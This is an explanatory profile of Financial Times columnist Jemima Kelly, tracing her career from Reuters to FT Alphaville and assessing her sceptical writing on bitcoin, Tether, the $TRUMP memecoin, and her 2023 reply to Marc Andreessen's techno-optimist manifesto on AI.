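# Jemima Kelly: from Reuters and FT Alphaville to Financial Times columnist

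## Who is Jemima Kelly, and how did she become a Financial Times columnist?

Jemima Kelly is a British journalist and a columnist at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. She covered currencies and bitcoin for the news agency Reuters, then moved to FT Alphaville, the newspaper's markets and finance blog, where she became known for sceptical articles on cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency, or crypto, refers to digital tokens, such as bitcoin, whose ownership is recorded on a shared ledger rather than in a bank's books.

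Kelly's career is useful to anyone who follows public debate about technology, because she has written about crypto under quite different rules. At Reuters she had to leave judgements to the people she interviewed. On Alphaville she could report and mock in the same paragraph, and as a columnist she argues a case under her own name. She has since written about artificial intelligence and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Readers of that later work have to decide how much weight to give the reputation she earned writing about crypto.

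### The career in order

Kelly has a BA from King's College London and worked at The Economist as an editorial assistant and reporter, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves among business journalists. The site gives no dates for the Economist job, but it probably came first, since her speaker page for the HowTheLightGetsIn festival lists her at Reuters from 2013 to 2018 and at the FT after that. At Reuters she was an intern, then a correspondent covering fund management and pensions, and later foreign exchange and financial technology.

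Sources disagree on when she moved to the FT. HowTheLightGetsIn says she went there after Reuters, which points to 2018, while Talking Biz News says she joined in 2020 "as a notebook columnist" (a notebook is a short, informal opinion piece). The earlier date is right, because Kelly was writing for Alphaville by about the middle of October 2018. In a blog post that month, the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard (2018) praised an article by "Jemima Kelly at FT Alphaville" on Civil, a start-up that hoped to support independent journalism with a blockchain, the kind of shared database that underlies bitcoin. His post includes a tweet of 11 October and treats Civil's sale of its own tokens as a flop. The sale closed a few days later. *Civil's token sale fails to hit target. What now?* (2018), from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that it raised less than $2 million against a minimum target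 of $8 million. Kelly's notebook column most likely began in 2020.

Talking Biz News mentioned the column in an undated notice that she was leaving for a sabbatical in Colombia and would return to the FT in a new role. The notice describes her as an Alphaville reporter and columnist, so it came after the column started in 2020. By the time Bitcoin 2023, a conference for bitcoin enthusiasts, listed her as a speaker, she had left Alphaville and had a weekly column, so the notice dates from between 2020 and 2023. The weekly column may well be the new role it mentioned. The conference also billed her as host of an FT podcast series, "A Sceptic's Guide to Crypto".

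### Bitcoin for a news agency

Kelly covered the bitcoin boom for Reuters in the autumn of 2017. On 23 October, Kelly and Keidan (2017) reported in *Big money stays away from booming bitcoin* that the value of all cryptocurrencies had risen tenfold that year, to more than $170 billion, but that pension funds, insurance companies and large mutual funds had stayed out of the market.

The small size of crypto hedge funds was one obstacle for institutional investors. Two were opening each week, and the research house Autonomous NEXT counted 110, with about $2.2 billion in assets altogether, or an average of $20 million each. Lex Sokolin, a partner there, said that most held between $5 million and $20 million, well below what most institutional investors would consider. The other obstacle was volatility. Bitcoin had lost about a third of its value in less than two weeks in September and had then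 almost doubled. James Butterfill of ETF Securities said that a large investment firm's risk-budgeting committee would look at such an asset's past price movements, calculate how much risk it would add to the whole portfolio, and rule out a large holding.

Kelly and Keidan also explained how bitcoin's market capitalisation (the price of one unit multiplied by the number in existence) had reached almost $100 billion. Almost 17 million bitcoins existed, at a price near $6,000. The total was up from $15 billion in January and exceeded the value of the bank Morgan Stanley. Ken Dickson of Aberdeen Standard Investments gave them a reason to be wary of that figure. If the supply is truly fixed, he said, demand alone sets the price, and demand depends largely on sentiment, so one should expect huge swings.

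Less than a month later, bitcoin was trading at nearly $8,000 and Kelly was reporting from a Reuters investment summit held across five cities. In *Bubbly bitcoin not worth the wager*, published on 17 November, Kelly (2017) wrote that most of the investors there said they had not been tempted by it. Sankaran Naren, of the Indian fund manager ICICI Prudential, compared bitcoin to the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century. Katsunori Sago, chief investment officer of Japan Post Bank, put its fair value at about $100. Peter Fitzgerald of Aviva Investors said that people who thought bitcoin overpriced were not betting against it because a bubble can grow much bigger and last much longer than anyone predicts, and those betting on a fall lose money in the meantime.

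Kelly does not call bitcoin a bubble in her own voice in either story. A news agency sells the same text to many publishers, so the text cannot include the reporter's opinions. The Indian newspaper Business Standard, for example, ran the November story with a note that none of its own journalists had been involved. An agency reporter can give prices, dates and definitions, and can summarise what the people she interviewed agreed on. She cannot predict the price or make fun of a source, and she is expected to find someone who disagrees. Kelly described "bubble" as "the broad consensus among participants" and included a dissenting view in each story. In October, Alistair Milne, the co-founder of a digital currency fund, likened crypto funds to the hedge funds of the early 1990s, which rich individuals had bought long before institutions did. In November, the fund manager Mike Novogratz thought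 institutions were six to eight months from adopting bitcoin.

Under these rules, the reporter still chooses whom to ring, which comparison to draw and what goes at the top. A little of Kelly's later tone also comes through in the October story, whose second paragraph opens "Yet for all the hype". The stories show what professional investors thought of bitcoin in late 2017 and why, but not whether they were right. Most of those investors worked for institutions with strong reasons to avoid anything new and volatile. Kelly shared the October byline with Keidan, and the November story credits six other reporters.

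### What FT Alphaville is

Alphaville, which the FT launched in 2006, is free to read. InPublishing's *Financial Times launches free FT Alphaville newsletter on Substack* gives the blog's stated audience as "smart, informed, questioning, sometimes obsessive and occasionally unserious". The team also runs finance-themed pub quizzes and a tongue-in-cheek merchandise shop.

FT Alphaville is somewhere between a news report and a column. Robin Wigglesworth, who became editor in 2022, does not regard it as an opinion site. He described it to Alex Sword, in *FT Alphaville Editor on engagement, contrarianism and controversy in financial services*, as a place where people who know a subject dig deep into whatever interests them. They are free to hold strong opinions about what they find and to express them in puns, memes and "snark". The blog has twice published heavily sarcastic apologies for its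 scepticism about bitcoin. Wigglesworth tries never to say whether a price will go up or down, and readers who shout at him for not "getting it" do not bother him, but he does worry about being wrong about how something works. He took over after Kelly's early years on the blog, so he was describing its house style, not her work in particular.

Climateer Investing's *Crypto Conferences, 2018 Style* (2018) excerpted, without a byline, an October 2018 Alphaville post that gives a fair idea of the result. The writer had gone to a conference on blockchain and the future of humanity at the Methodist Central Hall in Westminster, where two Conservative parliamentarians were speaking. As an ordinary news report would, the post gave some background on one of them, Eddie Hughes, an MP who had campaigned for a "blockchain for Bloxwich", a town in his constituency. The other, Lord Holmes, told the audience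 that everything needed to make a success of blockchain was already known and only had to be optimised. An agency reporter would have quoted him and then called a sceptic, but the Alphaville writer quoted him at length and added, "Yeah! When did everyone stop optimising stuff?"

The writer uses the joke to point out that the speech had no content to report, but readers have to trust the writer's sense of what is ridiculous. In the Reuters stories, they could weigh the views of several named experts whose employers were known.

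Kelly took to blogging. Her Qwoted profile, *Jemima Kelly*, which dates from her years on Alphaville, describes her as "best known for snark, sarc & Sark" (Sark is one of the Channel Islands). Izabella Kaminska, who edited the blog from 2017 to 2022, had been sceptical about crypto there for much longer than Kelly. In *Izabella Kaminska on Synthesising Trust*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov credits Kaminska and her colleagues with more than a decade of critical attention to crypto, and adds that even Kaminska had come to have some second thoughts. Kelly's articles on bitcoin belong to that tradition, and her own contribution lies in the particular claims she checked.

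### The column

Crypto is now a small part of what she writes about. HowTheLightGetsIn lists her subjects as society, politics and ideas, "ranging from culture wars to crypto". It also mentions long reads, travel pieces and "Adventures in Woo Woo", a quarterly series for HTSI, the FT's luxury supplement, formerly called How To Spend It. "Woo woo" is slang for mystical or unscientific belief.

Kelly's long reads depend on access to people and places. In late 2022 she got an invitation to Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's club in Florida, and met Trump there. She wrote about the visit for the FT's magazine and published a second piece in early 2024, according to *Jemima Kelly*, the writer Ian Leslie's notes to an episode of his podcast. In October 2025 Leslie, in *The Ruffian*, quoted the opening of another piece, in which she is in a Porsche in London with Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who argues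 against democracy. Leslie writes in *Jemima Kelly Part II* that her speciality is getting into exclusive social worlds and winning the trust of the people inside them. His assessment is a friendly one. He has had her on his podcast several times, and HowTheLightGetsIn prints his praise on her page.

Kelly's criticism of crypto does not extend to all new technology. In her FT column of 4 May 2023, *Has Twitter discovered a better way of correcting online falsehoods?*, which the site Today in the Markets reposted, she praised Community Notes, the feature that lets Twitter's users attach corrections to other people's posts. But she began the column by groaning at a promise by Elon Musk, the company's owner, to make Twitter the most accurate source of information in the world. She then cited two of his own false or misleading tweets, one about having the funding to take Tesla private and one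 about children's immunity to Covid-19.

She then explained how the feature works. A contributor writes a note under a tweet that seems false or lacking in context, and other contributors vote on whether the note is helpful. Twitter publishes it only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. It infers those points of view from how people have rated earlier notes, without asking about their politics.

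Kelly preferred this to conventional fact-checking, which she thought valuable but too often "a political weapon". Agreement among many people dilutes the error or bias of any one of them. Notes are labelled "readers added context", which leaves room for facts to be contested. Because contributors are anonymous, they gain nothing by showing off.

Kelly also had doubts, mostly about who takes part. Agreement among contributors does not mean much if the group leans one way. Most of the corrected tweets she had seen came from people on the left. One of them, the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan, had called the feature a weapon of the right, though Kelly thought the note on his tweet was fair. Molly White, a Wikipedia editor who describes herself as a leftist, told her that she had largely stopped contributing since Musk bought the company. Kelly saw that if people on the left stay away because they think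 the notes lean right, the notes could come to lean right. She still concluded that Twitter was "providing a model for a fairer, more transparent way to correct untruths", a verdict that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023) picked out for its audience of journalists.

Professional fact-checkers were less impressed. Poynter (2023) reported that Alex Mahadevan, of the institute's MediaWise programme, told a gathering of fact-checkers in Seoul on 30 June 2023 that Community Notes had mostly failed. He was speaking for a profession that the feature might replace, but later figures give his claim some support. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas had found that more than 90 per cent of submitted notes are never published. The share of English notes that Twitter (by then X) published had fallen from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9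 per cent.

Kelly was right that Twitter was providing a model, at least in the sense that Meta and TikTok have both taken up the approach. The low publication rate casts doubt on her other hope, that notes would correct falsehoods before they spread, in time for the 2024 presidential election. The rate does not by itself prove failure, since the voting exists to stop bad or partisan notes, and some of the unpublished notes must have deserved to be stopped. But a correct note that gets too few votes does not help, because nobody outside the system sees it. Kelly had explained this to her readers but did not ask how many notes would fall short.

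## How did she test claims about cryptocurrency?

Kelly usually tests a claim about crypto by picking out one number or word and asking what it stands for. The clearest example is her January 2021 Alphaville article, *No, bitcoin is not "the ninth-most-valuable asset in the world"*. Bitcoin's price had quadrupled in three months, and enthusiasts were ranking it alongside the world's largest companies. David Rosenthal (2021), a retired Silicon Valley engineer who has written about crypto for years, quoted her reply at length in *The Bitcoin "Price"* and added his own commentary.

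### The ninth-most-valuable asset

The ranking rested on bitcoin's market capitalisation. Kelly worked it out from a record price of $37,751 and a supply of about 18.6 million coins:

$37,751 × 18.6 million ≈ $702 billion

Kelly put the total at "just over $665bn", a little below the values of Tesla and Alibaba. Her two numbers do not produce that total, which would require a price of about $35,750. She probably copied it when bitcoin was trading below its record. The error does not weaken her argument, because she thought the total meant very little whatever its size.

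Her main objection was that bitcoin is not a company. A company's market capitalisation is roughly what a buyer would have to pay to own all of it. The company also has assets and profits, so analysts can compare its share price with its earnings to judge whether the shares are expensive or cheap. Bitcoin has only its network of holders, and if they left, Kelly wrote, nothing would remain. She granted that ordinary money also depends on faith, but that faith is in governments, while bitcoin's holders have to trust that other people will keep trusting it. She called this "a faith in faith", in a passage that the blog Observational Epidemiology reproduced in *It would have been wrong somehow* (2021).

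Kelly also doubted both numbers in the sum. She cited estimates that about a fifth of the coins had been lost for good and more than 63 per cent had not moved in a year. Leaving out the lost coins reduces the total to about $560 billion, and counting only coins that had moved within the year reduces it to $260 billion at most. She added that 2.8 per cent of bitcoin addresses controlled 95 per cent of the supply. That figure is weaker evidence of concentrated ownership than it looks, because an exchange can keep thousands of customers' coins at one address, and one holder can use many addresses.

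Kelly also thought the price was unreliable because so few coins were for sale at any moment. A pseudonymous critic, Trolly McTrollface, pointed out on Twitter that a sale of just 150 bitcoins one Saturday had knocked 10 per cent off the price. Even at the record price, those coins would have sold for less than $5.7 million, yet a 10 per cent fall takes about $70 billion off the market capitalisation. Kelly called that measure "nonsense multiplied". More than 2,000 wallets held over 1,000 bitcoins each, and she asked what would happen if the owner of just one tried to sell all its coins. She thought this was why holders urged one another to "HODL", crypto slang for refusing to sell.

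Rosenthal's commentary gives a reason not to generalize from the Saturday sale. Bitcoin's network pays new coins to miners, the people whose computers process its transactions, and 150 coins was about four hours' worth of that reward. He estimated that miners had to sell about 225 coins a day to cover their costs. If so, the market was absorbing more than 150 coins on an ordinary day without a crash. The Saturday seller probably sold when there were unusually few buyers. The sale shows that the price could be fragile, but selling 150 coins would not normally move it by a tenth.

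Much of Kelly's argument also applies to companies. Tesla's market capitalisation is likewise the last share price multiplied by the total number of shares, though only a small fraction of them trade on a given day. Nobody could sell the whole company at that price in an afternoon, and founders with large stakes may not sell for years. Compilers of share indices often allow for this by counting only the shares that are free to trade. Bitcoin's market capitalisation is the same kind of figure as Tesla's, though thin trading and concentrated ownership make it rougher.

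Someone who bought every Tesla share would own factories, cash and a claim on future profits, which analysts can check the share price against, while a buyer of every bitcoin would own a payment network with no other users.

Gold complicates Kelly's argument because, like bitcoin, it earns nothing, yet people multiply its price by the amount that has been mined to get a total value. Bitcoin's lack of earnings is a good reason not to rank it beside Tesla, but multiplying price by supply can still be useful for other purposes. Kelly had done so herself at Reuters to show how fast bitcoin was growing.

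She also checked other people's figures. Later in 2021 she wrote two posts about a report on bitcoin by the American bank Citi, the first headed *Hey Citi, your bitcoin report is embarrassingly bad*. Rosenthal quoted from the second in the comments under his own article. Kelly had been most shocked that the six analysts seemed not to know the difference between basis points and percentage points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so confusing the two puts a figure out by a factor of 100, compared with about 5 per cent for Kelly's own slip over the market capitalisation.

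### The dollars behind the price

Rosenthal thought Kelly had been too easy on bitcoin in one respect, because she assumed that people were paying for it in dollars when most trading was in tether. Tether is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, in this case one dollar, by holding matching reserves. If the issuer did not hold those reserves, bitcoin's dollar price would depend partly on dollars that did not exist.

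In May 2021 the issuer, also called Tether, published a breakdown of its reserves. David Gerard explained in *Tether publishes … two pie charts of its reserves* that a settlement with New York's attorney general required it to do so. CoinDesk, a crypto news site, reported that 75.85 per cent of the reserves on 31 March were in cash, cash equivalents and other short-term holdings. Another 12.55 per cent was in secured loans and 9.96 per cent in corporate bonds and precious metals.

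Cash made up 3.87 per cent of the first category, which was 75.85 per cent of the reserves, so it was about 2.9 per cent of the total. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Tether releases its reserve breakdown and only 3.87% is US dollars* (2021) gave cash's share of the category as its share of all the reserves. Commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, made up about half of the total.

*Tether's smoke and mirrors* (2021), a post on the blog Coppola Comment, argued that the real danger was a fall in the value of Tether's assets, not its shortage of cash. The shortage mattered less because holders normally sell their tethers on an exchange, and Tether's terms allowed it to delay repayment or pay in something other than dollars. But Tether's assets exceeded its liabilities by only 0.36 per cent of a balance sheet of just over $40 billion, so a loss of half a per cent would have left it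 unable to cover every token. In 2008 the Reserve Primary money market fund fell to 97 cents on the dollar after losses on Lehman Brothers debt, which was enough to start a run.

Tether survived, and by late 2023 it was reporting a surplus of $3.2 billion with about $85 billion of tokens in circulation, according to Fortune (2023). Relative to the tokens in circulation, that surplus was roughly ten times as large as in 2021. However, the figures were Tether's own, and Fortune still found the company an enigma.

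### A Sceptic's Guide to Crypto

In 2022, after a crash in crypto prices, Kelly hosted a five-part season of the FT's technology podcast, Tech Tonic, about whether crypto and the blockchain had a future. The FT introduced her as an "avowed crypto sceptic" in the trailer, *Coming soon*.

The first episode of *A sceptic's guide to crypto* covered the boom and the crash. Kelly's guests included Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a vast amount of bitcoin, and Jackson Palmer, who co-created the joke currency Dogecoin. She also spoke to Wajahat Mughal, a crypto YouTuber, and Scott Chipolina, the FT's digital assets correspondent.

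The second episode was about why the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was betting on Web3, a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains. Chris Dixon, who ran the firm's crypto fund, argued for it, and Molly White, whom Kelly later interviewed about Community Notes, criticized it. Kelly's colleague John Thornhill, rather than Kelly herself, interviewed Dixon, according to the Financial Times notes for the episode.

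The fourth episode, "the church of bitcoin", returned to the idea of "faith in faith" from her 2021 article. Kelly asked what bitcoin's devotees believe and whether they amount to a cult. Her guests included Nic Carter, an investor who still believed in bitcoin; Aviv Milner, an investor the Financial Times called an "apostate"; and Amanda Montell, who has written a book on the language of cults.

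In a September 2022 review collected by the podcast site Chartable, a British listener wrote that Kelly was "far more than a sceptic" and had clearly come to hate the industry. The listener had wanted balance, and was reminded of the people who once said online shopping would never catch on. This is a single review, and believers did get a hearing in each of these episodes, but the complaint has some merit. A host who has already made up her mind chooses the questions and the order in which listeners hear the answers, and calling bitcoin a church encourages them to treat its supporters' arguments as signs of faith.

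Digital Money Box's *Despite Financial Times FUD, Bitcoin Is Not Crypto* (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt) raised a more specific objection ten months into the fall in prices. It disputed Kelly's comparison of bitcoin to a pyramid scheme. Such a scheme collapses when new money stops coming in, but money had been pouring out of bitcoin for months and the network was still running, with miners devoting a record amount of computing power to it.

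This is a good answer to the literal charge that bitcoin is a pyramid scheme, because such a scheme fails when it cannot make its promised payments, and bitcoin comes with no promised payments. The mining record is weaker support for the defence, since it measures what miners spend rather than what investors will get back. Bitcoin pays no income, so a holder can profit only by selling to someone willing to pay more.

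### The $TRUMP memecoin

In an article of 6 October 2025, Kelly turned from crypto's value to its uses. Richard Murphy, a British tax campaigner, discussed the article the next day in Tax Research UK's *Crypto's murky core* (2025). Kelly wrote that "murky dealings aren't the bug, they're the whole point." By Murphy's account, she argued that crypto had always been a way of getting round rules and had little to do with innovation.

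Her main example was $TRUMP, a memecoin, which is a token that trades on a joke or a famous name and usually has no other use. Donald Trump had given a dinner for its top buyers. According to Murphy's summary of her figures, he made at least $350 million from the launch before the token lost more than 80% of its value. She also noted that Reform UK had become the first major British party to accept crypto donations, which Ireland has banned.

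Murphy went beyond the passages he quoted when he called fraud crypto's "business model" and predicted that governments would end up paying for the next crash.

The memecoin figures show that a seller can do very well out of a token while its buyers do badly, but not that this is the "whole point" of crypto. Kaminska, Kelly's former editor at Alphaville, told Morozov that she stood by everything she had written about crypto but had changed her mind about bitcoin's purpose. She now saw it as a "backup of last resort" for people cut off from ordinary finance by wars, embargoes or an authoritarian government. Such a backup has to work without official permission, which makes it useful to criminals as well as dissidents. Kelly and Kaminska could agree on how bitcoin works and still disagree about whether the world is better off with it.

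### The apology and the price

Supporters of bitcoin answer such criticism by pointing to its rise in price. When bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, readers told FT Alphaville that it owed them an apology, and the blog published a mock one. The crypto site ForkLog named its author as Bryce Elder, another Alphaville journalist. Elder summarised 14 years of posts in which the blog had described bitcoin as inefficient for payments, unreliable as a store of value and a "negative-sum game", in which players collectively take out less than they put in. "We stand by every single one of those posts," he wrote. He said he was sorry if anyone had relied on them and missed out on "a thing whose number has gone up".

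Some readers thought he was refusing to face facts. One quoted the line often credited to Keynes about changing one's mind when the facts change. Another said that bitcoin holders had never listened to Alphaville, and that it should apologise to its own subscribers. The second reader had a point, since a joke did little for anyone who had missed a large gain by staying out of bitcoin because of the blog.

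But a higher price refutes only some kinds of claim, such as a forecast that the price will fall by a certain date. It does not make bitcoin quicker to use. In a talk he published as *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025), Rosenthal said that the network can handle about seven transactions a second, and that a cautious seller should wait an hour or more before treating a payment as final. A rising price also does not show that a token's promoters are honest, or that market capitalisation measures what holders could get for their coins. A price that stays high for many years does count against the sceptical idea that the supply of believers will soon run out. Kaminska thought it would be negligent to ignore how long bitcoin had lasted.

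In February 2026 Kelly made a claim that could be tested against bitcoin's price, unlike most of her claims in the 2021 article. Bitcoin had peaked at about $126,000 the previous October, according to Prof G Media, and had then lost almost half its value. Her column appeared under the headline "Bitcoin is still about $69,000 too high", which was roughly the whole price. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin bulls spot bottoming signs as longtime bears take victory laps* (2026) noted that the FT changed the figure to $70,000 when bitcoin rose overnight. Kelly wrote that bitcoin would end up "splattered on the ground" and that it was running out of "greater fools", the later buyers who will pay even more for an overpriced asset. She was writing as a columnist by then, whereas Alphaville's editor avoids such predictions.

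She also challenged the forecast by bitcoin's supporters that a friendly president would push the price up. ChainCatcher's *The Financial Times published an article criticizing cryptocurrencies* summarises her argument that the price had lost all its gains since Trump's re-election, even though he had set up a bitcoin reserve, pardoned crypto criminals and let Americans hold crypto in their pensions. This counts against the claim that political support would hold the price up for good. It does not show that the support had no effect, since, as Prof G Media points out, Trump's moves had set off repeated rallies before the peak.

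Her own forecast is weak because it has no date. No rise in the price during her readers' lifetimes could prove her wrong. She said she could not predict when the final "death spiral" would come and that there might be more rebounds. Bitcoin Is Dead, a site that collects predictions of bitcoin's demise, has an extract on its page *Bitcoin Is Still About $69,000 Too High* (2026). The extract ends with Kelly asking whether bitcoin will still be going in 100 years.

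Jeff John Roberts, who edits Fortune's crypto coverage, called the column a "witty but bad faith take" in *Crypto is facing an identity crisis* (2026). He did not explain the charge of bad faith, but he gave reasons to expect a recovery. He wrote that each crash had been shorter and milder than the last, and that the many people who held bitcoin through a BlackRock fund showed no sign of selling. CoinDesk half-seriously suggested that gloating by sceptics was a sign that the price was near its lowest point.

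Bitcoin stood at $69,282 on the day of Kelly's column. On 5 December 2026 it fell as low as $40,906.74, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). A day later, Noah Smith's *A requiem for Bitcoin* (2026) put it at $43,000. At Smith's price, $100 of bitcoin bought when the column came out would have been worth about $62. ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) reported that the price had dropped by 25 per cent in five days, to its lowest in nearly three years.

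So Kelly was right about the direction, at least over those ten months. Her explanation is more doubtful. She had said that people were realizing that bitcoin was based on "thin air". Smith, an economics blogger, wrote that most sellers in December were afraid that AI, now superhuman at mathematics, could break the cryptography that protects bitcoin. Someone could have that fear and still believe that a secure bitcoin would be worth a great deal.

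At $43,000, bitcoin was still 14 per cent above the price in her 2021 article and more than five times its price when she wrote about it for Reuters in November 2017. Smith, who bought that year, calculated that he had made 12 to 13 per cent a year, about the same as he would have made from an American share index.

The price also hasn't come close to zero, which Kelly considers bitcoin's "true value", according to Yahoo Finance's *Bitcoin's 'True Value' Is $0, Says Under Fire Financial Times Columnist* (2026). One of her arguments there is that rival coins destroy bitcoin's scarcity. Only 21 million bitcoins can exist, but anyone can launch another coin that does the same job. Elder made the same point in the mock apology, then listed what a copy would lack: the existing infrastructure, the tolerance of regulators, links to mainstream finance and the appeal of being first. Those advantages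 may not justify a price of $43,000 a coin, but they suggest that bitcoin is worth more than nothing.

### The questions she keeps asking

Kelly comes back to the same few questions in these pieces, and a reader can put them to any new crypto product.

- What goes into the number? In the market capitalisation article she broke an impressive total into a price and a supply, and then looked at each.
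- Is the arithmetic right? She put this to Citi's analysts, and it caught her out over the $665 billion.
- Could the holders actually sell? The 150-coin sale was her evidence that many of them could not, at least at the advertised price.
- What is left if people stop believing? This is the question behind the podcast's "church of bitcoin" episode and the column of February 2026, and it is the hardest of them to settle with evidence.
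- Who has made money, and from whom? Her figures on the $TRUMP memecoin give an answer for one token, which is more than most arguments about crypto in general can offer.

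## What has she written about AI and effective altruism, and does her crypto work carry over?

Kelly's views on AI are much harder to establish than her views on bitcoin. She set out an argument about AI in one October 2023 FT column. Any other columns on AI are hard to find outside the paywall, as is anything she may have written about effective altruism or Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruism donor who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX. HowTheLightGetsIn does not list AI among her subjects. Her reputation as a crypto sceptic is a poor guide to her views on AI, because other crypto sceptics have disagreed about it.

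### The techno-optimist manifesto

The 2023 column was a reply to Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had featured in her podcast on crypto. On 16 October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a 5,000-word essay arguing that more technology could solve any material problem and that slowing AI would cost lives. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) led with his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets.

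Kelly apparently replied the same week. Two blogs ran her column through software that changed the wording, then reposted it under the title *I Read Andreessens ‘technooptimist Manifesto So You Dont Have To* (2023). The two versions make the same argument but have hardly any sentences in common, so it is safe to paraphrase her from them but not to quote her.

Andreessen had taken up "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop faster. They call people who would rather slow down "decels". Kelly was not sure whether she was one. She doubted that halting AI was useful or even possible, since Western countries were not the only ones working on it. But she was convinced that Andreessen's blind trust in technology was dangerous.

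Her example came from Sam Harris's podcast. Andreessen described artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, as a huge and detailed mirror of humanity. When Harris objected that it would then reflect the evil in people too, Andreessen replied that the good guys win in every story.

Kelly also thought the optimism was self-serving. Brian Armstrong, the founder of Coinbase, a crypto exchange that Andreessen's firm had invested in, had thanked Andreessen for the manifesto and complained about "decel" talk at elite gatherings. Kelly pointed out that Armstrong was worth about $3.3 billion, thanks to an exchange offering 242 cryptocurrencies she considered more or less worthless, and that he was complaining about elites to a man worth $1.8 billion. She had heard the same populist talk for years from crypto promoters who were enriching themselves. She was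 not surprised that Andreessen never mentioned crypto, given how the crypto market had performed since his firm launched a $4.5 billion crypto fund the year before.

Jeff John Roberts, who would accuse Kelly of bad faith over bitcoin in 2026, also noticed that the manifesto left out crypto. Writing in Fortune (2023), he agreed with some of it, including its complaints about bureaucracy and stagnant political leadership, but found the omission strange. He wondered whether it pointed to a rift inside the firm, a kinder explanation than Kelly's.

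People can profit from a belief and still be right, so Armstrong's fortune is a reason to check what Andreessen says about AI, but not to reject it. Kelly's counterexamples are a stronger objection. Anyone who holds that technology is always good has to explain away every harmful technology. She offered crypto, then smartphones and social media, which she blamed for damaging children's mental health. But AI could turn out well even if crypto did not, and Andreessen could say that the harm from phones is one more problem for technology to solve.

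Kelly answered that the gravest problems call for compassion, kindness and love, which don't scale. This was a dig at Andreessen, who had written that love doesn't scale and that we should stick with money. A reader in Seattle, Paul Drexler, wrote to the FT to praise the column.

### Three years on

In the column, Kelly accused only those who wanted AI to go faster of self-interest. She did not dismiss warnings of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to human extinction. She also did not argue that AI companies were overvalued or that their systems could do less than people said, so what has happened to AI shares and the technology since 2023 is not evidence for or against her argument.

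By September 2026, leading figures in the AI industry were themselves calling for a slowdown, which bears on Kelly's doubt about halting AI. Martin Wolf, another FT columnist, supported them in a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026). He thought slowing innovation would be difficult, both practically and politically, but was the right decision. Kelly could agree without contradicting herself, since slowing AI is a smaller step than stopping it. Her reason for doubt still applies, because a slowdown in the West might achieve little if other countries carried on.

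The industry's calls for a slowdown are harder to judge by motive. In 2023 Kelly could point out that the people cheering for faster AI stood to gain from it. Three years later, people with large investments in AI were asking for it to go slower. Some readers will find them more believable because they seem to be arguing against their own interests. Others will suspect them of wanting rules that hold back smaller rivals. Knowing what they own doesn't settle which reading is right or how dangerous AI is.

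### Effective altruism and FTX

Bankman-Fried took up effective altruism as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (Shroff and Reavis, 2024). He was drawn to "earning to give", the idea that people with lucrative careers should earn as much as they can and give it away. In 2014 he joined the trading firm Jane Street, where he gave half his salary to charity and discovered crypto. He later founded the exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. He received a 25-year sentence for what Mother Jones calls one of the biggest financial crimes in history.

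Kelly's podcast season on crypto began on 21 August 2022, less than three months before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. She was asking whether crypto had a future while magazines were still putting him on their covers. The timing doesn't show that she foresaw the fraud, and the Financial Times summary of the opening episode mentions neither him nor his exchange.

Her colleague Martin Sandbu wrote the FT's long 2023 essay on whether effective altruism could survive Bankman-Fried's fall. He also discussed the movement with Soumaya Keynes on an FT podcast, *What’s wrong with effective altruism?* The FT's introduction said that a movement once known for bed nets and deworming pills seemed to have declined into excuses for making money and "freak-outs about AI and the end of humanity". Kelly's 2023 column doesn't show whether she agrees, because it attacked Andreessen's complacency and did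 not discuss effective altruism.

### What carries over from crypto

In the column, Kelly compared the way Andreessen's admirers talked with the way crypto promoters talk, and she used crypto as an example of technology doing harm. Her complaint about blind trust also recalls the podcast episode in which she asked whether bitcoin's devotees belong to a cult. But that connection is only an inference, and people with no interest in crypto have also called technological optimism a faith.

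Her question about who makes money, and from whom, works as well for AI as it did for the $TRUMP memecoin. It calls for the same kind of evidence, such as who owns a stake, who charges the fees and who has just raised a fund. Questions about valuation also carry over, though the answers may differ. Bitcoin has no earnings to compare with its price, whereas an AI company has sales and costs. Its shares may still be far too expensive, but a critic would have to show that from its accounts and prospects.

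Experience with crypto can mislead a critic about what AI can do. Bitcoin is slow because of how its network works, so a complaint about its speed from years ago still holds, but the limits of AI systems keep changing. AI's usefulness also depends less on belief, since a program that writes working code will go on doing so after investors lose faith in the company that made it.

Molly White, the crypto critic who had been a guest on Kelly's podcast, ran into this problem herself. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), she explained that she had put off writing about AI because, after years of covering crypto, it was too easy to assume that all hype was alike. Her first tests had gone badly, and she had privately written the tools off before spending more time with them.

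Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reported eight errors in one of her newsletters, and she counted five as real, including one inside a quotation. ChatGPT wrote a short program that converted a list of blogs from one file format to another once she had filled in the file's location. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered so much plausible but useless code for a browser extension that she switched it off. She compared the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

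White decided that AI tools were "more broadly useful than blockchains" but came with "similarly monstrous costs". She meant the models' use of electricity and water, and the poor pay of the workers who prepare their training data, some of whom suffer psychological harm from the material they have to view. She also warned that critics who dismiss AI outright lose readers who have found it helpful. David Gerard, who praised Kelly's work as early as 2018, has been less willing to separate the two technologies. In February, Gerard (2026) wrote in *The obnoxious GitHub OpenClaw AI bot is … a crypto bro* that "AI is still Crypto 2."

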